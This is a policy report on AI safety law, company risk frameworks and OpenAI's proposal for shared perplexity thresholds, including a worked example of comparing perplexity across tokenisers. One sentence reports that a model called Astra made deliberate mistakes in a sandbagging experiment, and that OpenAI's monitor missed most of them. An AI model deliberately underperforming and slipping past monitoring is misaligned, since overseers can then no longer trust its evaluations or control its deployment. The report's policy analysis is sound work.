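These laws can apply to smaller disasters than a company's own policy does. The framework OpenAI uses to comply with the EU and California rules covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher bar for severe harm. A model could therefore be below OpenAI's own thresholds and still pose a risk that the company must assess by law.

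GovAI finds the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the EU and California expect developers to report. But Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing what the law requires of it.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Incident records can therefore become evidence in court, which gives companies a reason to take them seriously but also to be careful about what they write down.

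None of the three laws sets a common test score at which a developer must stop. Developers choose their own thresholds, and a developer with strict thresholds may fall behind competitors with looser ones.

### Shared thresholds for the industry

In an essay on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). According to Anews, he wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring had to improve before anyone crossed each threshold.

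Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in the 30 November post that called for limits on superintelligent systems. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It gave its own pause in September as an example of a costly decision made without knowing what its competitors were doing.

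OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", but Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' values are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same probability, 10^−150. One divides it into 250 pieces and has a perplexity of 10^(150/250), or about 4.0. The other divides it into 200 pieces and has a perplexity of 10^(150/200), or about 5.6. The second model looks worse, although both predicted the passage equally well.

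Developers could solve this problem by calculating perplexity per character, which would be about 1.4 for both models. They would also need to use the same passages and keep them out of the training data. An outside body could choose the passages and run the test, which would make the values easier to verify.

Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so developers could stay below a limit based only on perplexity by putting more effort into the later stages of training. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

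For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models. This is sensible because many other safeguards depend on monitoring. The threshold could be difficult to meet, since OpenAI's own monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes in the sandbagging experiment. The post doesn't specify a perplexity value for the threshold or how much bad behaviour a monitor would have to catch.

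thezvi called the release of OpenAI's perplexity data "an excellent sign". InfoCom points out that the post leaves open how enforcement of the limits would work and what role governments could have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development only hours earlier.

A voluntary agreement could begin sooner than a law, but each company would have to trust the others' measurements, and any of them could leave when the limit became expensive. Anthropic thinks independent bodies could review developers' arguments in the short run, and that regulation would probably work best in the long run. It wants countries to use similar standards of evidence so that they don't compete by weakening their rules.
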